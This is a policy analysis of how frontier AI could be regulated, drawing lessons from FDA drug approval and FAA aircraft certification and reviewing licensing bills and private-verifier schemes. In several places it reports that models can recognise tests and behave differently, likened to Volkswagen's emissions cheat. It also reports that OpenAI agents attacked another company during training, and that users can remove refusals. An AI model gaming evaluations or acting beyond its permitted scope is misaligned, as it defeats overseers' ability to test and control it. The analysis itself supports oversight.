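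If AI developers paid fees at the FDA's rate, ten applications would raise $46 million, about three times the reported budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute. Each fee would be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

For difficult decisions the FDA can consult a committee of outside specialists, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but it does not have to follow their advice. In November 2020 ten of eleven committee members voted that the one favourable large trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the other member was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it reduced protein deposits in the brain and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then restricted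 payment largely to patients in trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer abandoned the drug. The committee's public vote had given doctors and insurers a reason to be wary of it.

### Wrong approvals and harmful delays

The FDA can harm people by approving a bad drug or by keeping a good one from them. The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known example of a bad approval. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A Lancet study by Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) used the medical records of about 1.4 million Californians to estimate that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

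Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons after the FDA approves them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, the FDA later issued a serious new warning or the product left the market for safety reasons. Only three were withdrawn. Most of the 71 approvals were therefore not mistakes, but the FDA had made them without knowing about an important risk. The first warning typically came about four years after approval.

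Drug trials can miss rare side effects partly because they include too few patients. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people can therefore miss a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them will be harmed.

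The harm from delay is harder to measure because nobody knows which patients an unavailable drug would have saved. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated the benefit of the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law. They put a monetary value on getting drugs sooner and converted it into a gain of well over 100,000 years of life, and perhaps as many as 310,000. They calculated that unsafe drugs approved under the new system had led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. These figures depend heavily on what patients and insurers were willing to pay, so they are much less direct than a count of deaths. But they suggest that the slow reviews of the 1980s had done considerable harm.

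The FDA became faster largely by using fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. But its review deadlines may have made some approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Downing and colleagues also found more problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. An AI regulator with a strict deadline and too few staff could likewise approve more systems that later have safety problems.

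The right balance between approving bad products and rejecting good ones depends on what is at stake. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving a useless drug would do patients the least harm overall. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found that the best limit was 24 to 28 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. A similar calculation for AI would favour a lenient standard for a model whose worst likely failure is bad code, and a strict one for a model that could help start a pandemic. It would also have to count harm to people who never used the model, whereas an unsafe drug mostly harms the patients who take it.

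### Changes approved in advance

By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Unlike a drug's chemical composition, software changes after approval. If each update needed a new application, manufacturers might leave known faults in place to avoid the paperwork.

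A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA with its original application for a device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

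Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version at once, provided that it finds at least as many strokes as the old one in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would need a new review, because the plan covered only strokes.

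Rost considers this the FDA's most transferable idea. A plan for Alder, the imaginary frontier model of earlier sections, could let its developer fix errors and strengthen refusals freely, but require an outside review if the model exceeded a stated score on a hacking test. Companies already set such thresholds in their safety frameworks, but they enforce them themselves. A regulator would have to approve Alder's plan and be able to punish the developer for going beyond it.

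### How the FAA relies on manufacturers

The FAA certifies that an aircraft's design meets its safety standards, that the factory can reproduce the design reliably, and that each finished aircraft matches it. The government has used private individuals for some of this work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA set up its present system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets approved companies choose employees to do checks on the agency's behalf, so that the agency can concentrate its staff on new or safety-critical technology.

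In many aircraft projects, manufacturers' engineers and other delegates do more than 90 percent of the certification work, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress, helps explain why the FAA needs them. Its certification service had about 1,350 employees to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than an outsider could.

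The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward, which affected how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between it and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

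In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017.

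On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX would cause about 27 times as many deaths per flight hour as it considered acceptable. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not corrected. It nevertheless judged that new instructions for pilots would reduce the risk enough for the MAX to keep flying until Boeing corrected the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

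### What the inquiries found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld important information. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. Investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and the law did not require Boeing to report the test.

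Boeing employees had also planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised it as a new function. An employee representing the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2015 another employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which occurred in both crashes. Boeing did not share questions like this outside the company.

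In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a later survey, 56 percent of FAA certification staff said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety.

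Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, supported the report's main points. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. The FAA had certified an unsafe aircraft even though, according to the auditors, it and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

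### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control. Under section 44741 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the agency must itself approve each new delegated employee, normally within 30 days, and can withdraw its approval at any time. Section 44742 makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with these employees' work. Interference includes threatening them or giving them other duties that conflict with their checks.

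Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including software that changes how an aircraft handles. The FAA can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, the same maximum as under California's AI law. According to Elias, the FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the delegated teams at large manufacturers, and check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety assessments. It may no longer pay staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

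Congress had earlier instructed the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual, with an exception, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile. The 2020 Act also deleted that instruction.

The reform has not solved the problem of independence. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against delegated staff, but that managers could still punish them through pay and layoff decisions. That January, a fuselage panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a useful intermediate power that put pressure on Boeing without shutting it down.

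### What transfers to AI

Drug and aircraft regulators have several advantages that an AI regulator would lack.

| | New drug | New airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can measure | Patients' health, compared with a control group | Compliance with detailed standards and estimated failure rates | Some dangerous skills, but loss of control only indirectly |
| How fixed the product is | The same compound for years | A certified design, with controlled changes | Frequent new versions, and behaviour that varies with tools and instructions |
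| Intended use | A named condition and dose | Flight within stated limits | Almost any task on a computer |
| Test methods | Decades of controlled trials | Decades of engineering tests and crash investigations | Several important tests only a year or two old |
| When serious harm can begin | The first human trial | The first flight | Training or internal deployment |

The lack of a defined use is probably the easiest of these differences to overcome. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for conditions the FDA never considered, so drug approval doesn't cover every use either. An AI regulator could focus on a few catastrophic uses, such as help with biological weapons, and leave ordinary mistakes to other laws.

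Measuring the danger is harder with AI than with drugs, because nobody can ethically or safely run a trial that counts pandemics the way a drug trial counts heart attacks. Testers have to measure an earlier sign, such as whether a model helps beginners complete laboratory tasks, and judge how well it predicts a catastrophe. Such substitutes can mislead, as when aducanumab reduced the protein deposits but did not convince the experts that it helped patients.

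New versions of AI models also arrive faster than the FDA reviews drugs. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 within five months. A standard ten-month review begun on the first release date would end in April 2027, and even a six-month priority review would have ended a month after version 5.2 came out. Change control plans could spare minor versions a full review, but letting the manufacturer decide what counts as minor is dangerous. With the 737 MAX, Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system to avoid closer examination. An AI developer would have the same reason to describe a major new capability as an update, so the regulator would need to run its own tests on some of the versions that the developer said were covered by its plan.

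AI has one advantage over drugs in that testers can run the same model 30,000 times without endangering a patient. If it never fails, the formula used in drug trials puts its failure rate below about one in 10,000. But at that rate, a model that performs ten million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that often identify their situation as a possible test.

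Rost's paper compares six arrangements for governing AI and examines where their best features would fail. Change control plans and public testing tools fail when a model can recognise a test and adapt to it. Compulsory incident reporting fails when the reporting company is also the system's only overseer. International nuclear inspection works because inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but they would have nothing comparable to count or detect when assessing an AI model's capabilities.

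Rost offers these judgements as one analyst's hypotheses, and they cover the FDA's rules for AI devices, not drug or aircraft approval. Drug and aircraft manufacturers also report on themselves, but doctors, airlines and crash investigators see many of the same failures, so a manufacturer that hides one risks exposure. When a developer uses a model only internally, no such outsiders see its failures.

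Other regulators have dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, if the law gave it access to those records. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive software on purpose and could explain it to investigators, whereas an AI developer might not know that its model behaved differently during tests.

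An AI regulator could also grant permission in stages, as the FDA does with drug trials. The FDA gets involved before the final application and lets a company expose more people to a drug only as evidence accumulates. Similarly, a model could be allowed to work first in an isolated test environment, then for a small group of staff, then across the company and finally for the public. The first permission would have to come much earlier than it does for drugs because a model, unlike an untested compound in its container, can harm outsiders during development. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were still in training and testing.

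*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but that they need to make several preparations before applying it. Until then, a new AI regulator would be tempted to copy the FAA and delegate most of the work to the companies, which already employ the people who can do it. The 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least choose the delegates, protect their pay and require them to report serious doubts to it directly. It should also keep enough specialists of its own to examine anything new. A new AI regulator would have less experience to guide it than the FAA, which had worked with aircraft for decades and still delegated review of the software that mattered most.

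## Proposals to license frontier AI

A licensing law would forbid companies to build or release a frontier model without a public authority's permission. Current European and American rules rely mainly on penalizing companies afterwards. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues set out options for licensing, but thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of that time could burden developers more than the risks warranted. The attack on Hugging Face has made it easier to argue that today's models are dangerous enough to justify licensing.

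### What a licence could cover

Governments could license a company, a training run, a release or the hardware.

| What needs a licence | What the authority would examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, procedures, staff and record | A well-run company builds a dangerous model |
| The training run | Planned computing, expected abilities, protection against theft and escape | The model develops abilities that nobody predicted |
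| The release | Test results and safeguards for the finished model | Theft, misuse by staff or an accident before release |
| The hardware | Who holds large numbers of advanced chips and how they use them | Somebody builds a dangerous model with few chips |

A release licence for Alder, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, would work like drug approval. Anderljung and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Someone could steal Alder before its release, or the company might never sell it and use it only to develop other products. A development licence could require strong security and a risk assessment before each large training run. American law already controls some dangerous research in this way. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it flies, and most laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

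*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual route to licensing. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already have to write safety cases. Eventually regulators might approve each run in advance, as they do for rocket launches, and use independent test results to decide whether a model can be released.

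Belfield proposes enforcing the rules by controlling access to chips, so that a company that refused oversight could not get enough of them to train a frontier model. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to find hidden training runs. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared run. The test would show auditors whether a chip was in use without revealing what it was computing.

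Some proposals go beyond licensing. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a licensing regulator with bans on some kinds of AI, including systems that improve other AI systems. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits instead of letting developers apply for permission to build them.

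Other American plans are closer to ordinary licensing. In 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, but only for models more advanced than any that then existed (Senator Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require approval before sale from the Department of Energy, which has powerful supercomputers and long experience of national security research (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards or licensing (Legisletter, *S. 2938*).

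Sexton's plan, published for Third Way in August 2026, would require developers to submit models above a set level of training and capability for review before release. Either CAISI or private auditors licensed by the government would review the models, and developers could not release one that failed. People who defend critical infrastructure would receive approved models first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and, where possible, be reversible.

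*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, borrows from the rules for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories take stricter precautions with deadlier microbes. If tests showed that the model Alder could help someone make a pathogen, for instance, its developer might have to guard the weights more closely. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were still in development. They would have full access to the companies' models and facilities.

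The proposal does not require a licence or provide for examiners to refuse a release. Its penalties are mainly for defence contractors that hide serious risks. But the scale could supply a public rule about what each kind of model requires, which every licensing plan needs.

Several politicians instead want governments to be able to block models. In September 2026 senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy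 can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A licence makes a company wait until an official agrees, while a blocking power lets it go ahead unless an official stops it. An understaffed agency would therefore hold up many safe models under licensing and let some dangerous ones through under a blocking power.

### The argument for licensing

The argument for licensing has four premises: some releases cannot be undone, companies have a financial incentive to hurry, tests can detect the danger, and an agency can judge their results.

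No order can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Even if a model stays on its developer's servers, others can copy some of its abilities. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, trying to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research suggested that such copies do not match the original, but people can make them without the developer's help.

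Opponents can reply that most leading models run on company servers, where a recall works, as it did with Fable 5. But a recall comes too late if someone has already obtained instructions for a pathogen or stolen the weights. This premise therefore supports licensing the publication of weights and the release of models with the most dangerous abilities much better than it supports licensing every chatbot update. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a power to stop and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as separate gaps in regulation.

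Companies have a financial incentive to release models early because they keep the profits while other people bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing Alder now instead of in a month would earn its developer an extra $2 billion but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the world would be better off if the developer waited. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. For a company of that size, the expected loss would be at most $1.3 billion, so releasing Alder now would be profitable.

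These figures are invented, and companies sometimes wait. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had concerns. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to competitors. In November some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on, and Dario Amodei rejected the idea, according to a New York Times article quoted by Hashim and colleagues. A licensing law would make every company it covers wait. Making companies pay for the damage they cause would also encourage caution, but a company worth $1.3 trillion could not pay for $10 trillion of damage.

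A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards and more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before release.

The premise about tests is the weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a plan for federal oversight because the plan's most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist, including measures of loss of control and of AI that improves itself. It expects these methods to take years to develop. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, thinks the government should act as a referee instead of a regulator, partly because model testing has "limited reliability".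 This objection is stronger because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

Supporters can answer that licensing would require Alder's developer to show that the model was safe enough, instead of requiring officials to show that it was dangerous. But this helps only if the developer can produce good evidence. If no test can show that an advanced model will stay under control, a strict agency would have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, while a lenient one would issue licences that gave little assurance of safety.

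An agency could partly avoid this problem by basing licences on things inspectors can check, such as whether the weights are secure and whether agents can reach the internet during tests. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest an intermediate category for models whose tests reveal no severe risk but leave considerable uncertainty. Developers could release these under close monitoring and with limits on who receives the weights. If no clear evidence of severe risk had emerged after perhaps 12 months, the limits could end.

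Even good tests need people who can interpret the results, and CAISI's budget is far too small for a licensing agency. Congress could increase it, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than speed. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, argues that governments could build on standards already emerging in industry. That would save time, but it would also give the companies more influence over the tests they must pass.

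### How long a review can take

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. The table applies the White House's 30-day limit and the FDA's ten-month target (304 days from 9 June) to a developer that finishes new versions at the same interval.

| | 30-day review | Ten-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the review compared with the gap between versions | 20% | 199% |
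| Average number of versions under review at once | 0.2 | 2 |
| Time between versions if work on the next cannot start until the last is approved | 183 days | 457 days |

If five developers each submitted a new model every five months, a licensing agency that took ten months per review would have about ten models under review at once, compared with an average of one if each review took 30 days.

Slow licensing reviews that apply only to releases could make oversight worse in one respect. The developer's staff could use each model while it was under review, so they would usually be about two versions ahead of the public. Outside researchers would wait longer to study the models the company relied on most. Requiring a licence for development would avoid this by slowing the company's own progress too. Some supporters would welcome that, but with ten-month reviews each version would take about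 three times as long to produce.

An agency could reduce the delay by starting work during training. Sexton wants evaluations to run throughout development, and resident examiners would already know a model by the time its developer applied for permission. An agency that licensed training runs might also handle fewer cases than one that licensed releases, because developers can produce several versions from one large run. Belfield expected in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

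### Capture and political misuse

Critics suspect that large companies want licensing because it would protect them from competition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for testing models before deployment, and Microsoft wants such tests to be compulsory. The MisAnthropic Statement, which people on opposite sides of the AI safety debate signed in November, accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", as Hashim and colleagues report. Industry support is a reason to look at who would find the rules hardest to meet, though it does not make licensing a bad idea.

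Compliance costs would probably matter little to companies that already spend billions of dollars on computing, but they could be a serious burden for a new company approaching the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, and a high threshold would exempt most of them. Large companies could still influence the rules in other ways, for example by persuading the agency to treat all open-weight models as unsafe, which would remove a cheap alternative to their own products. Stan reported that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the voluntary framework, so the companies most likely to object to such a rule had little chance to do so.

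Licensing could also be misused for political ends. A president could delay a critic's model, or an official could withhold a licence until a chatbot gives different answers about an election. Sexton replies that the government already has this power in practice, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, so a law with published standards would reduce the risk. This is convincing only if the law also limits the existing powers. Otherwise the government could license Alder and still use export controls to take it off the market.

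Congress could give the decision to an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms. But Trump has dismissed members of several such commissions, so fixed terms offer limited protection. A narrower remit would also help. Examiners under the November framework would deal only with national security, not with what models may discuss or how companies run their business.

### Foreign and open-weight models

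An American licensing law would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China and publishing its weights. The United States could forbid American companies from selling access to that model, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading it. The law could also weaken American developers, the companies it could best control, if they had to wait for licences while foreign competitors did not.

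Judging by past models, holding back one company's model might delay similar capabilities by only months. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later DeepMind had developed Gopher, which performed better on many tests, according to a comparison by Anderljung and colleagues. A delay of that length could still be valuable if it gave defenders time to repair software or governments time to prepare for a new biological threat.

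Belfield proposes extending control over chips to other countries. An international agency would check national licensing systems, and countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain for these chips have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield assumes that frontier models will continue to need huge amounts of computing. Better algorithms, or methods of training across many scattered data centres, would weaken this control. The plan also requires countries that make parts of the chips to agree to withhold them.

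Licensing open-weight models made in the United States would restrict researchers and small companies, who can study and adapt these models without a large developer's permission. Users can also remove a model's refusals, so an agency would have to judge what the model could do after users had modified it. The agency could reasonably set a higher standard for publishing Alder's weights than for letting customers use Alder on the company's servers.

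### Free speech and the powers of Congress

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated putting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rule. A federal appeals court decided in his favour in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rule. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects computer source code.

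Developers could use these cases to challenge an AI licence. The First Amendment argument seems weaker for a model's weights than for source code, because programmers read code to exchange ideas but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. But a model's answers are words that people read, and lawyers disagree about how far the amendment protects them.

A licensing law that restricted help with hacking or biological weapons, whatever the user's political views, would be easier to defend than one that judged opinions. Anderljung and colleagues include highly persuasive disinformation among their examples of dangerous capabilities. An agency that refused a licence because a model could produce such disinformation would have to decide which messages were false or harmful, and would probably face a much stronger challenge.

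The Supreme Court has also set conditions for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it struck down the state's system for approving films before cinemas showed them. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. If judges treated an AI licence as a restriction on speech, an agency might have to meet similar conditions, which would make a ten-month review hard to defend.

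The Supreme Court's ruling in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) also limits what the president can do without Congress. The Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide certain questions of great economic and political importance. Requiring every frontier developer to have a licence would probably be such a question. The Fable 5 dispute showed that export law is a weak basis for a licensing requirement, and Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any such requirement.

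To license frontier AI, Congress would have to state which models need a licence, who decides and by what standard. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so a vague definition would invite lawsuits. But a very precise one could be out of date within a year.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. It mainly criticizes the use of training computation to decide which models the law covers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time reasoning before it replied. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training computation almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB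 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed that month.

Training computation is also hard to count. Companies use existing models to write training data for new ones, and a law would have to specify whether that computing counts and how to treat failed runs that restart from an earlier snapshot. Counting would be even harder if a company used a large, regulated model to find a way to train an equally capable one with much less computing. Lawmakers could settle each of these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the limit.

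Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing. They expect this to apply to perhaps five to ten American firms. Regulators could examine everything such a company did, including how it protected secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They would not have to wait for a release, so the rules could cover internal deployment from the start. Banking and insurance regulators already work this way, partly because financial products change quickly. California and New York have partly adopted this approach by reserving their main duties for developers with large revenues, though they also kept a computing threshold.

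Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom to regulate but leave open how strict the rules should be, so their proposal could include a licence for each company. A licensed developer could release ordinary updates without waiting for approval, which would largely solve the problem of speed. But regulators might be reluctant to revoke a major developer's licence, as the case of Credit Suisse suggests, so they would also need smaller penalties, such as a temporary ban on larger training runs.

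A spending threshold could also miss a small company that copies some of a leading model's abilities by training on its answers, or that finds a cheaper method. And a large company's good procedures do not guarantee that its next model will be safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may still have to apply to particular models. Congress could license the largest developers as companies and require separate permission only for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon.

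## Licensed private verifiers: the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813

A government that cannot hire enough people to check AI companies could license private firms to do it. In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation describes their idea, the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways to meet them.

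A government might decide, for example, that no model may give a beginner serious help with making a pathogen. One licensed firm might check a model against this rule by watching volunteers do laboratory work with its help, and another by studying the model's internal workings. Each AI company would have to hire one of these firms, and the government would cancel the licence of any firm that passed a dangerous model. Private firms can pay higher salaries than a government department, and they can adopt a better test without waiting for a new law.

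The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, and SB 813, a California law, resemble this idea. Both call the private firms independent verification organisations (IVOs), or verifiers for short.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

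| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
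| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The annual auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. This addresses a gap in California's SB 53, under which a company can comply fully with a weak plan. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of 20 July, when it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

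King supports the bill but points out two gaps. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to count as very large, so a start-up could spend far more than $10 billion on a dangerous model and avoid verification because it had no revenue. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms let companies train equally capable models with less computing. King would let either revenue or spending trigger verification, and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

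### What a verifier would do

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep their methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan. Each very large developer would then choose a licensed verifier.

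The verifier would have a legal right to see unredacted records, examine systems and question staff, whereas the evaluators now inside AI companies have only the access their contracts allow. It would also have to consider models the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

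The verifier would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects Alder, the imaginary model from earlier sections, to bring $50 billion in benefits. Alder passes if the verifier puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 1,000, because the expected harm is then $10 billion. At one in 100, the expected harm rises to $100 billion and Alder fails.

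Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement even on what the key risks are. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Alder, and its developer could hire the more optimistic one. The Under Secretary could limit this problem by approving only similar methods, but that would reduce the competition the scheme depends on.

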